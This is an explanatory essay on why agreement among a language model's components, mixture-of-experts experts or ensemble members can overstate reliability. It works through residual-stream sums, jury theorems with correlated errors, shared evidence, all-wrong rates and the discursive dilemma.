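# Why agreement among internal components may not make a model's judgment reliable

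## How a model combines the outputs of its parts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A component is any part whose output contributes to the model's answer, from a single neuron to a whole network in a group of networks. An aggregation rule, such as a sum or a majority vote, combines the outputs of many components into one.

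Agreement among a model's components may add little evidence for an answer, because the components can share sources of error, much as witnesses who all read the same newspaper add little to what it reported. Components can share these sources through their training data, their design or the other components whose outputs they use. Models also contain a good deal of redundancy, meaning that several components can do the same work. Redundancy occurs inside a single network, among the parallel subnetworks of a "mixture of experts", and in ensembles of whole models. Each of these combines outputs by a different rule, and agreement means something different in each.

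### Addition inside one network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block of neurons, which works on each position separately. Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

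After the last layer the model multiplies the total by a fixed matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can therefore write the logits as a plain sum:

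logits = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward blocks + contribution of the input vector

A normalisation step rescales the total, but researchers usually treat it as a constant factor. So every component raises or lowers the score of every candidate answer, and researchers can calculate by how much. For instance, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids has heads that each handle one row, column or box and lower the scores of digits already present there.

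*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) applied this kind of accounting to simple facts in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads use the subject and raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others use the words "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward blocks raise the scores of countries in general. Italy scores highest because all these mechanisms raise its score, although most of them could not have produced the answer alone. Some also raise the scores of irrelevant answers. For example, one head raises "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. The researchers kept only prompts for which the correct answer was already among the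 model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so the study provides evidence about how the sum succeeds but very little about how it fails.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a toy classifier that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "no" is always 1.5. The classifier therefore answers "yes" for 12, which scores 2, and "no" for 4, which scores only 1. Adding the two circuits' outputs gives the right answer for every number, although neither circuit could do the task alone.

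Suppose, though, that training had also produced a second copy of the evenness circuit. The number 4 would then score 2 points, and the classifier would wrongly label it divisible by 6. Both copies would correctly detect that 4 is even, but counting both would cause the error. Chughtai and colleagues exclude such duplicates from their definition of additive computation because adding two identical components only makes the model more confident.

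### Weighted selection behind a router

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, in which the router scores every expert for the current token and picks the k experts with the highest scores. Softmax turns those k scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a typical open model, runs 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token. Newer models choose from many more experts. The router in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, picks 16 out of 896, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), and two further "shared" experts process every token.

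The model then adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to the residual stream, exactly as it would add the output of an ordinary feed-forward block (*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026). The residual stream is itself a sum, and the experts' combined output is one of its terms.

The 120 experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B does not run contribute nothing to its output, so any agreement is only among the eight that the router picked. Separate experts may also have the same skills. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tendency for models with a few large experts to learn the same common capabilities several times over. Shared experts are partly a response to this duplication. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek, for example, introduced them to hold common knowledge so that the routed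 experts could specialise.

### Averaging and voting in an ensemble

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, or of several runs of one model. The simplest method is a majority vote on the final answers. If the members also supply probabilities, the ensemble can average them, which statisticians call linear pooling. It can instead average the logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling.

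The method of combining outputs can change which answer the model selects. Suppose two members each give answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, while a third gives A 1% and B 99%. A majority vote picks A. Averaging the probabilities favors B, 53% to 47%. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights favors B by more, about 72% to 28%, because it multiplies the members' probabilities, so the third member's 1% greatly lowers A's score.

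Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that logarithmic pooling describes any network whose logits split into a sum, which covers attention heads as well as ensembles. Duplicates have very different effects in the two cases, because the weights in an ensemble normally sum to one, while every contribution to the residual stream counts in full. If a component on its own would give "yes" a probability of 73% (a lead of 1 in the logits), averaging it with an exact copy of itself leaves the probability at 73%. Adding the two, as a transformer does, doubles the lead to 2, which corresponds to 88%. A model's stated confidence can therefore rise merely because it contains the same component twice, even though the copy adds no new information.

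### Agreement, reliability and robustness

Components agree when they favour the same answer. Reliability is the probability that the combined answer is correct on a stated set of inputs. Robustness is how well performance holds up when parts fail or inputs change. These three properties are often correlated, so it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

If three components all give Sydney the highest score as the capital of Australia, they agree completely, but their combined answer is wrong. The system can lose one of these components and still give the same wrong answer.

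By contrast, the divisible-by-6 classifier is perfectly reliable, even though its two circuits agree little and it has no robustness to damage. It is right about every number, including 4, for which one circuit adds a point and the other does not. But deleting the circuit that tests for divisibility by 3 leaves every number below 1.5 points, so the classifier answers "no" to everything and misses every multiple of 6.

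### When errors coincide

Suppose two components answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and each gets seven right. Those scores do not determine how reliable their answers are when they agree, because that depends on whether they get the same questions wrong.

| Overlap of errors | One component is wrong on | The other is wrong on | They agree on | Share of agreed answers that are right | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
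| Complete | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 10 questions | 7 of 10 (70%) | 1 |
| One question | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 questions | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.05 |
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 questions | 4 of 4 (100%) | −0.43 |

The last column gives the error correlation, ρ (rho), between the two components across the questions. It is 1 if they always err together, 0 if their errors are uncorrelated, and negative if they err together less often than expected by chance. Here, chance alone would produce about one shared error (0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9), so ρ is close to zero for the pair with one shared error.

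With complete overlap the two components agree on everything, and someone who consults both is no better off than someone who consults one. The pair with no overlap agrees on only four questions but is right on all of them. The general rule for two components of equal accuracy p, on yes-or-no questions, follows from counting the ways to agree. Both are right with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

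[p² + ρp(1 − p)] / [p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)]

Suppose two components each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When they agree, their answer is right 84% of the time if ρ is 0, 75% if ρ is 0.5, and still only 70% if ρ is 1.

One cannot estimate ρ from how often two components agree overall, because two components that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the wrong answers matched. This measure differs slightly from ρ, which registers that both erred but ignores which wrong answer each gave. On a test with three wrong options per question, random errors would match a third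 of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. A user who checked the first model's answers against the second's would have been falsely reassured on roughly one question in five.

### How far the comparison with voters goes

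The comparison with voters suits ensembles well. Each member produces a complete answer before the answers are combined, can be scored alone, and can be removed without changing the others' outputs. Jury theorems, the mathematical results on when majorities are right, apply fairly directly, and so does the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another.

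The comparison fits poorly within a single network. A head that raises the scores of all countries is not usefully described as voting for Italy. Developers train the heads and neurons together to improve the final output, so a head can be useful in combination with others without being right on its own. Later components also use the outputs of earlier ones. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. A late component that supports the same answer as an early one may therefore just be passing on what it received.

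A head's contribution to the sum does not show how the output would change if that head were removed. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final vector is a sum, but changing one term changes all the later terms in ways that no simple formula predicts. Counting the components for and against an output can also mistake correction for disagreement. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that, in a small transformer that continues sequences of vectors, heads in the earliest layer push towards the correct output and heads in the last layer push against it. The proposed explanation is that the early heads overshoot and the late heads correct them.

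Lee and colleagues model a network's parts as "subagents", each with its own probability distribution over outcomes. Their algebra works for any way of splitting the logits into a sum, so it cannot show that a particular head holds an opinion.

Experts behind a router are an intermediate case. The experts in one layer process the same input in parallel and, like independent voters, don't use one another's outputs. But they all come from a single training run, and their output becomes part of the next layer's input.

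For an ensemble, researchers can estimate p and ρ on questions with known answers and put them into the formula. A head has no accuracy of its own, so they have to alter or remove it and observe the effect on the answer. In both cases, they need evidence to determine how much the components' agreement should raise confidence that the answer is right.

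## What mathematics says about votes that share errors

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters err independently. For groups with an odd number of members, Karge (2026) states in *Bridging Dependence* that a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

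If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time.

When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a majority vote becomes less accurate as more people vote, with its accuracy falling towards zero. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35.2% of the time, and among nine, 26.7%.

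The voters need not be equally accurate. According to Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Owen and colleagues proved in 1989 that the majority of a group of independent voters still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the voters' average accuracy exceeds one half. Independence is much harder to give up. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two main premises, independence and competence (being right more often than not), are in fundamental tension. Such a tension can arise when some questions are harder than others.

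### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose four questions in five are easy, and each voter is right on 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The average is again 70%. The voters err independently on any given question, but their errors are correlated across the whole set, because one voter's error makes it more likely that the question is hard and that the others have erred too. If we look at each question separately, the voters are independent but not competent on the hard ones. Averaging over all questions restores competence, but the errors are then correlated.

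Voting helps on the easy questions and hurts on the hard ones. A majority of three is right 76% of the time overall. With more voters, the majority becomes right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every hard one, so its accuracy approaches 80%, the share of easy questions. It first rises slightly above that, to almost 81% with 13 voters, then falls back as lucky majorities on the hard questions become rarer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival theorems in which some finite group size is best, or in which even enormous groups remain fallible, and both results hold for this group.

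Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* the general rule for repeated samples from one language model. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a plurality vote tends to the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common answer. With many possible answers, the most common one need not have a majority. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost certainly be right when six wrong answers each appear 10% of the time, but almost certainly wrong when one wrong answer appears 45% of the time.

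High average accuracy does not prevent this. For example, a model might always be right on 40% of yes-or-no questions and be right 45% of the time on each of the rest. A single sample would then be right 67% of the time, but a majority vote over very many samples would be right only 40% of the time.

For samples from one model, the error correlation ρ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Let p_k be the chance that a sample is right on question k, and let p̄ be the average of p_k over all questions. Two samples are both right with a probability equal to the average of p_k². Subtracting p̄² gives their covariance, which is simply the variance of p_k. Hence

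ρ = Var(p_k) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19. Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that on yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of a very large vote differs from that of a single sample by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ). If single samples are right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.8, a very large vote can raise or lower accuracy by at most 8.4 percentage points.

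### The effective number of votes

How many independent votes would carry as much information as n correlated ones? The usual answer comes from the variance of a sum. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance v = p(1 − p), and any two scores have covariance ρv. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

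Var(total) = nv + n(n − 1)ρv = nv[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of votes that are right. For m independent votes this variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ between votes is 0, n votes are worth n independent votes, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. For any positive ρ, the effective number of independent votes, n_eff, approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand votes are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

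This formula is useful, but it matches only variances, and the accuracy of a majority also depends on how the errors cluster. Two groups can have the same n, p and ρ, and therefore the same n_eff, while their majorities differ considerably in accuracy.

### The beta-binomial jury

A standard model of a correlated jury lets difficulty vary smoothly. For each question, nature draws the voters' chance of being right from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The voters then vote independently with that chance. The probability that exactly k of n voters are right is

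P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. The average accuracy is a / (a + b), and the formula for ρ in terms of difficulty gives ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

An urn that starts with seven balls marked "right" and three marked "wrong" can produce exactly the same votes. Each voter draws a ball, votes as it is marked, and returns it along with another of the same kind. Every voter is right 70% of the time, but each vote makes later votes more likely to match it, and ρ is 1/11. Berg and Ladha studied urns of this kind in the 1990s as a simple model of how opinions spread by contagion. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), they found that such a group is more reliable than an individual but does not approach certainty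 however large it becomes.

With a = 5 and b = 15/7, each voter is right 70% of the time and ρ is about 0.12. A majority of nine is right 81.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for independent voters. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 87.6%, the share of questions on which each voter's chance of being right, drawn from the beta distribution, is above one half.

### How much correlation a majority can tolerate

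In the late 1980s Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled a different source of correlation, an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader with probability c and otherwise uses their own judgment, and the leader is as accurate as everyone else. Karge calculates that the correlation between two votes is ρ = c², because they are linked only when both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability c².

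If the leader is wrong, a share (1 − c)p of a large group still votes correctly. When voters are right 70% of the time, this share exceeds one half as long as c is below 2/7, which means a ρ below about 0.08. A large group then outvotes a mistaken leader, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Just above that threshold, a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so it is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter. The effective number of votes does not reflect this jump, because its ceiling is about 12 on both sides of the threshold. For comparison, 13 independent voters would be right about 94% of the time.

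Other results require the correlation to be small, whatever its source. Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority in a large group still approaches certainty of being right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to a much wider class of voting rules, on the condition that the average covariance between voters shrinks to zero as the group grows. For yes-or-no questions, the share of right votes has mean p, the voters' average accuracy, and its variance tends to the average covariance as the group grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, the chance of a wrong majority is at most that variance divided by (p − ½)². For a large group of voters with 70% accuracy, this bound is about 5.25ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. An average correlation of 0.01 therefore guarantees that the majority errs no more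 than about 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors. At a correlation of 0.2 or more, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The average correlation between voters can be small even when some pairs are highly correlated. Suppose 900 voters form 100 groups of nine, where members of a group always vote alike and the groups vote independently of one another. The 900 votes are then equivalent to 100 independent votes, and adding groups increases that number without limit. Pivato similarly proves that in social networks where only neighbours are correlated, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the population grows, provided that the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population.

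Negatively correlated errors are even better than independent ones. If three voters are each wrong on 30% of questions, but never on the same ones, at most one is wrong on any question, so their majority is always right. Pivato concludes that a group seeking the truth cannot have too much negative correlation.

Positive correlation can also help voters who are usually wrong. A majority of nine independent voters with 40% accuracy is right 26.7% of the time, whereas nine such voters who always vote alike are right 40% of the time. Kaniovski has characterised more general cases in which dependence raises or lowers a jury's accuracy. According to Karge, the direction of the effect depends on both the voters' competence and the structure of the correlation. No single value of ρ therefore marks the point at which voting stops working.

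### Jurors who all see the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a source of correlation that adding more votes cannot remove. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each vote directly, as if each juror had witnessed the crime separately, but in a real court it affects the votes through shared evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, all the jurors see the same misleading evidence.

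Dietrich and List therefore assume that the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. To see how this differs from Condorcet's assumption, suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and you learn that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumption, you could infer nothing about the eleventh juror's vote from the other ten.

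They also redefine competence. An ideal observer would give the best possible reading of any body of evidence, but does not know the truth and can be misled. A juror is competent if they match that reading more than half of the time. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal reading approaches 1, so the probability that the verdict is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

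Suppose jurors share evidence that points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A juror is right after reading good evidence correctly or misreading misleading evidence, so the probability that one juror is right is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A majority vote is right 81.7% of the time with three jurors and 88.4% with nine. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 90% but never reaches it. If the jurors are more skilful, a smaller jury can get close to that limit, but raising the limit requires better evidence.

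The problem remains even when the jury is unanimous. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is equally reliable in both cases, a unanimous verdict from a jury of unlimited size still has a 10% chance of being wrong. A court that requires 95% certainty could never convict on such evidence. Dietrich and List prove more generally that this can happen, depending on how strictly a court defines reasonable doubt.

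The "body of evidence" includes everything the jurors hear from one another before they vote. An earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002), also allows for jurors who each notice only part of the evidence, because their information still comes from one common pool. The model is therefore a good fit for components that read the same prompt or learned from the same data. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the claim that huge groups are infallible results from unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, but the hard questions above show that this too needs some condition on how often voters tend towards the wrong answer.

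### Adding the same evidence more than once

Shared evidence causes another error when a system adds up degrees of confidence instead of counting votes. The odds of "yes" are its probability divided by the probability of "no". By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the answer is "yes" divided by its probability if the answer is "no". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Adding these amounts is exactly right when the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer.

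Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and a document favours "yes" by 4 to 1. Someone who reads it should believe "yes" with 80% confidence. If three components read that document and a rule adds their log-odds, the total is 3 × ln 4, which corresponds to odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence, but the document still supports only 80%. In general, adding the log-odds from n readers of the same evidence multiplies its log-odds by n.

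Double counting can also change the answer. Suppose three components read the same document, which favours "yes" by 2 to 1, while a fourth reads an independent document that favours "no" by 5 to 1. Treating all four readings as independent gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 5 in favour of "yes". But the two documents together give odds of 2 to 5, which makes "no" more likely, at 71%.

When the overlap between components' evidence is known, dividing the combined odds by the odds from the shared evidence corrects for counting it twice. Suppose one component uses a document that favors an answer by 4 to 1 and a table that favors it by 3 to 1, while another uses the same document and a chart that favors the answer by 2 to 1. Their odds are 12 to 1 and 8 to 1, which multiply to 96 to 1. Dividing by the shared 4 gives the correct odds of 24 to 1. Averaging the log-odds would avoid overconfidence when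 all the evidence is shared, but it would give too little weight to evidence that only one component has.

The logits of a neural network add in the same way, since the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is the log-odds. Training can compensate by shrinking the contributions of components that always use the same evidence. But a fixed amount of shrinkage will be wrong if the components use the same evidence on some inputs and different evidence on others.

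### Nine voters with a rare shared failure

A unanimous vote can be much less trustworthy than a divided one if there is a small chance that all the voters fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a model in which all voters fail together on some questions and err independently on the rest. Suppose nine voters are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and all nine fail together on 5%. Each must then be right on 0.70 / 0.95 = 73.7% of the other questions and wrong on 26.3%.

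This produces only a modest correlation. Two given voters are both wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263² = 0.1158, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 if they were independent. Dividing the difference by 0.7 × 0.3 gives ρ = 0.12.

Now suppose all nine agree. There are two main ways for this to happen:

- All nine are right, with probability 0.95 × 0.737⁹ = 0.0608.
- All nine are wrong, with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263⁹ = 0.0500, nearly all of it from the shared failure.

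The unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.0608 / (0.0608 + 0.0500), or about 55%.

If the vote is 8 to 1, the shared failure cannot have occurred, because it would have made all nine voters wrong. The voters must therefore have been independent on this question, so the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead. Each vote in that lead multiplies the odds by 0.737 / 0.263 = 2.8. A lead of seven gives 2.8⁷, or about 1,349 to 1, so the majority is right 99.9% of the time. In a 5 to 4 vote, the lead is one and the majority is right 74% of the time.

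If voters are independent and each is 70% accurate, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. When all nine voters agree, the odds are (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, which matches the formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). The following table compares the two groups with the beta-binomial jury described earlier, which has the same accuracy per voter and the same ρ as the group with a shared failure.

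| | Independent voters (ρ = 0) | Beta-binomial jury (ρ = 0.12) | Rare shared failure (ρ = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 majority is right | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 54.9% |
| 8–1 majority is right | 99.7% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 majority is right | 98.6% | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| 6–3 majority is right | 92.7% | 76.1% | 95.6% |
| 5–4 majority is right | 70.0% | 59.4% | 73.7% |
| Majority is right overall | 90.1% | 81.6% | 89.3% |
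| All nine are wrong | 0.002% | 0.23% | 5.0% |

The shared failure barely lowers the majority's overall accuracy, from 90.1% to 89.3%. But almost half of the majority's errors now occur in unanimous votes, which would almost never be wrong if the voters were independent.

Adding voters makes a unanimous answer less reliable, because a larger group is less likely to agree unanimously on the right answer, while the chance of a shared failure stays at 5%. A unanimous answer is right 85% of the time with three voters, 47% with ten, and only 4% with twenty. With twenty voters, reversing every unanimous verdict would give better results. As Pivato notes, Shapley and Grofman showed in 1984 that some patterns of correlation favour rules of this kind, in which an extra vote for an answer can count against it.

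To detect a shared failure from the votes alone, Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the amount of disagreement with what independent voters would produce. Among twenty independent voters with 90% accuracy, at least two will dissent about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certainly right. Too little dissent can thus be a sign of dependence, but they caution that easy questions also reduce dissent. In the table's examples, independent voters are unanimous on 4% of questions, the group with a shared failure on 11%, and the beta-binomial jury on 13%. The beta-binomial jury is right 98% of the time when it is unanimous, so identifying the dangerous group requires questions with known answers, not just a count of unanimous votes.

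### Pairwise correlation does not fix the all-wrong rate

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions on which every voter is wrong. In the table, it is about 22 times higher for one group than for another with the same accuracy and pairwise correlation. Chen proves with a simple example that no formula based on pairs could distinguish such groups. The example has three voters, A, B and C, and four equally common yes-or-no questions. Each voter gets two questions wrong.

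| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | nobody | C |

In both groups, every voter is wrong half of the time, and any two voters are both wrong on one question in four. Independent voters would have the same overlap, ½ × ½ = ¼, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second. Any statistic that uses only individual accuracies and pairwise overlaps gives both groups the same value, so it cannot determine β. Adding independent voters to each group extends the proof to larger groups.

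The majority is right on only one question in the first group and on three in the second, so the group that sometimes fails completely has the better majority. We can see why by counting pairs of wrong voters. Let w be the probability that two given voters are both wrong. A question with exactly two wrong voters contains one wrong pair, and a question with three contains three, so for any three voters the majority is wrong with probability 3w − 2β. If w stays fixed, a higher β means that the wrong votes are concentrated on fewer questions, so fewer majorities are wrong. A group can have an accurate majority and still be untrustworthy when it is unanimous.

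Estimates of β from pairwise data become less reliable as groups grow. Chen considers the single-factor Gaussian copula, a common statistical model in which one normally distributed hidden factor makes all voters more or less likely to err. When fitted to the accuracy and pairwise overlap of voters with a rare shared failure, the model gives the right β for two voters. As the group grows, its estimate falls towards zero, but the true β never falls below the rate of shared failure.

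### The ceiling on picking one member's answer

The all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, also limits the accuracy of some ways of combining answers. It applies to any rule that always outputs an answer given by at least one member, such as a majority vote or a router that sends each question to one model. When every member is wrong, the rule can only pick a wrong answer, so it can be right on at most 1 − β of questions.

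Only a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever any member has one, reaches this ceiling. It beats the best single member by the share of questions that member gets wrong, minus β. For the nine voters with a shared failure, the ceiling is 95%, so selection could add up to 25 points to an individual's 70%, while majority voting adds 19.

Chen credits the ceiling to earlier work by Kuncheva on combining classifiers, and adds a practical test. The tester grades all the members on a sample of questions, counts how often they all fail, and calculates a lower confidence limit for β. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives a probable upper bound on the accuracy of any selection rule, before anyone has built one. The test can show that combining models is not worthwhile, but a low β does not show that it is, because a high ceiling helps only if the rule can identify which member is right.

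The ceiling does not apply to rules that can produce an answer no member gave. Suppose one model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The first model would choose A and the second C, but averaging their probabilities selects B. If B is correct, the average is right although both models are wrong. The sum inside a transformer can do the same, as can the weighted sum in a mixture of experts. The ceiling also does not apply to a rule that reverses unanimous votes. With twenty voters and a 5% chance of shared failure, such a rule would be right on the questions that all twenty get wrong.

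## Consistent parts, inconsistent whole: the discursive dilemma

The results so far concern one question at a time, but most judgments depend on other judgments. A group that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

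| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. But the majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority that found a valid contract and the majority that found a breach.

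The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability (the conclusion-based procedure), in which case the defendant is found not liable. Or it can vote on the two premises and deduce the verdict from them (the premise-based procedure), in which case the defendant is found liable.

The legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager described such cases in the 1980s and 1990s, and the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the idea to any group that reasons together. According to *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018), "doctrinal paradox" refers to the conflict between the two procedures, while "discursive dilemma" also shifts attention to the contradiction within the whole set of propositions the group accepts.

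### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can meet all of the following conditions if a group has at least two members and judges at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation.

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual opinions, as long as each individual is rational.
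- **Anonymity:** swapping the opinions of two members never changes the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts (deductive closure).

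The judges show why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". Judges 1 and 3 accept P, Judges 2 and 3 accept Q, and Judges 1 and 2 accept "not both P and Q", so each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that equal numbers must lead to equal treatment, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P. The argument extends to every larger odd-sized group if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. In even-sized groups, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation is enough to cause a contradiction.

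The proof does not assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes, or even to one that always adopts the minority view.

Later theorems replace systematicity, the most questionable of these conditions, with the weaker condition of independence, under which the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition. The result that Mongin calls the canonical theorem of the field concerns sets of propositions in which a chain of conditional entailments leads from any one to any other. For such sets, the only rules that satisfy independence, preserve unanimous judgments and never switch from accepting a proposition to rejecting it because it gained a supporter are dictatorships, in which one member's opinions always become the group's. The theorem applies to the contract case if the judges also vote on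 the legal rule itself.

### Ways out

Every way to avoid the theorem's result gives up one of its conditions. A group could restrict the combinations of opinions its members may hold. List showed that majority voting is always consistent for an odd number of voters if they can line up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says "yes" is to one side of everyone who says "no". The middle voter then belongs to every majority, so the group adopts that voter's consistent opinions. The three judges cannot line up this way. Judge 3 agrees with each colleague on one premise and so would have to stand in the middle, but would then be the only "yes" on liability, with a "no" on either side.

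A supermajority rule gives up completeness. Requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes to decide each of k propositions guarantees consistency. For the three questions in the contract case, that means more than two thirds. Each majority is exactly two thirds, so the court would not decide any of the three questions.

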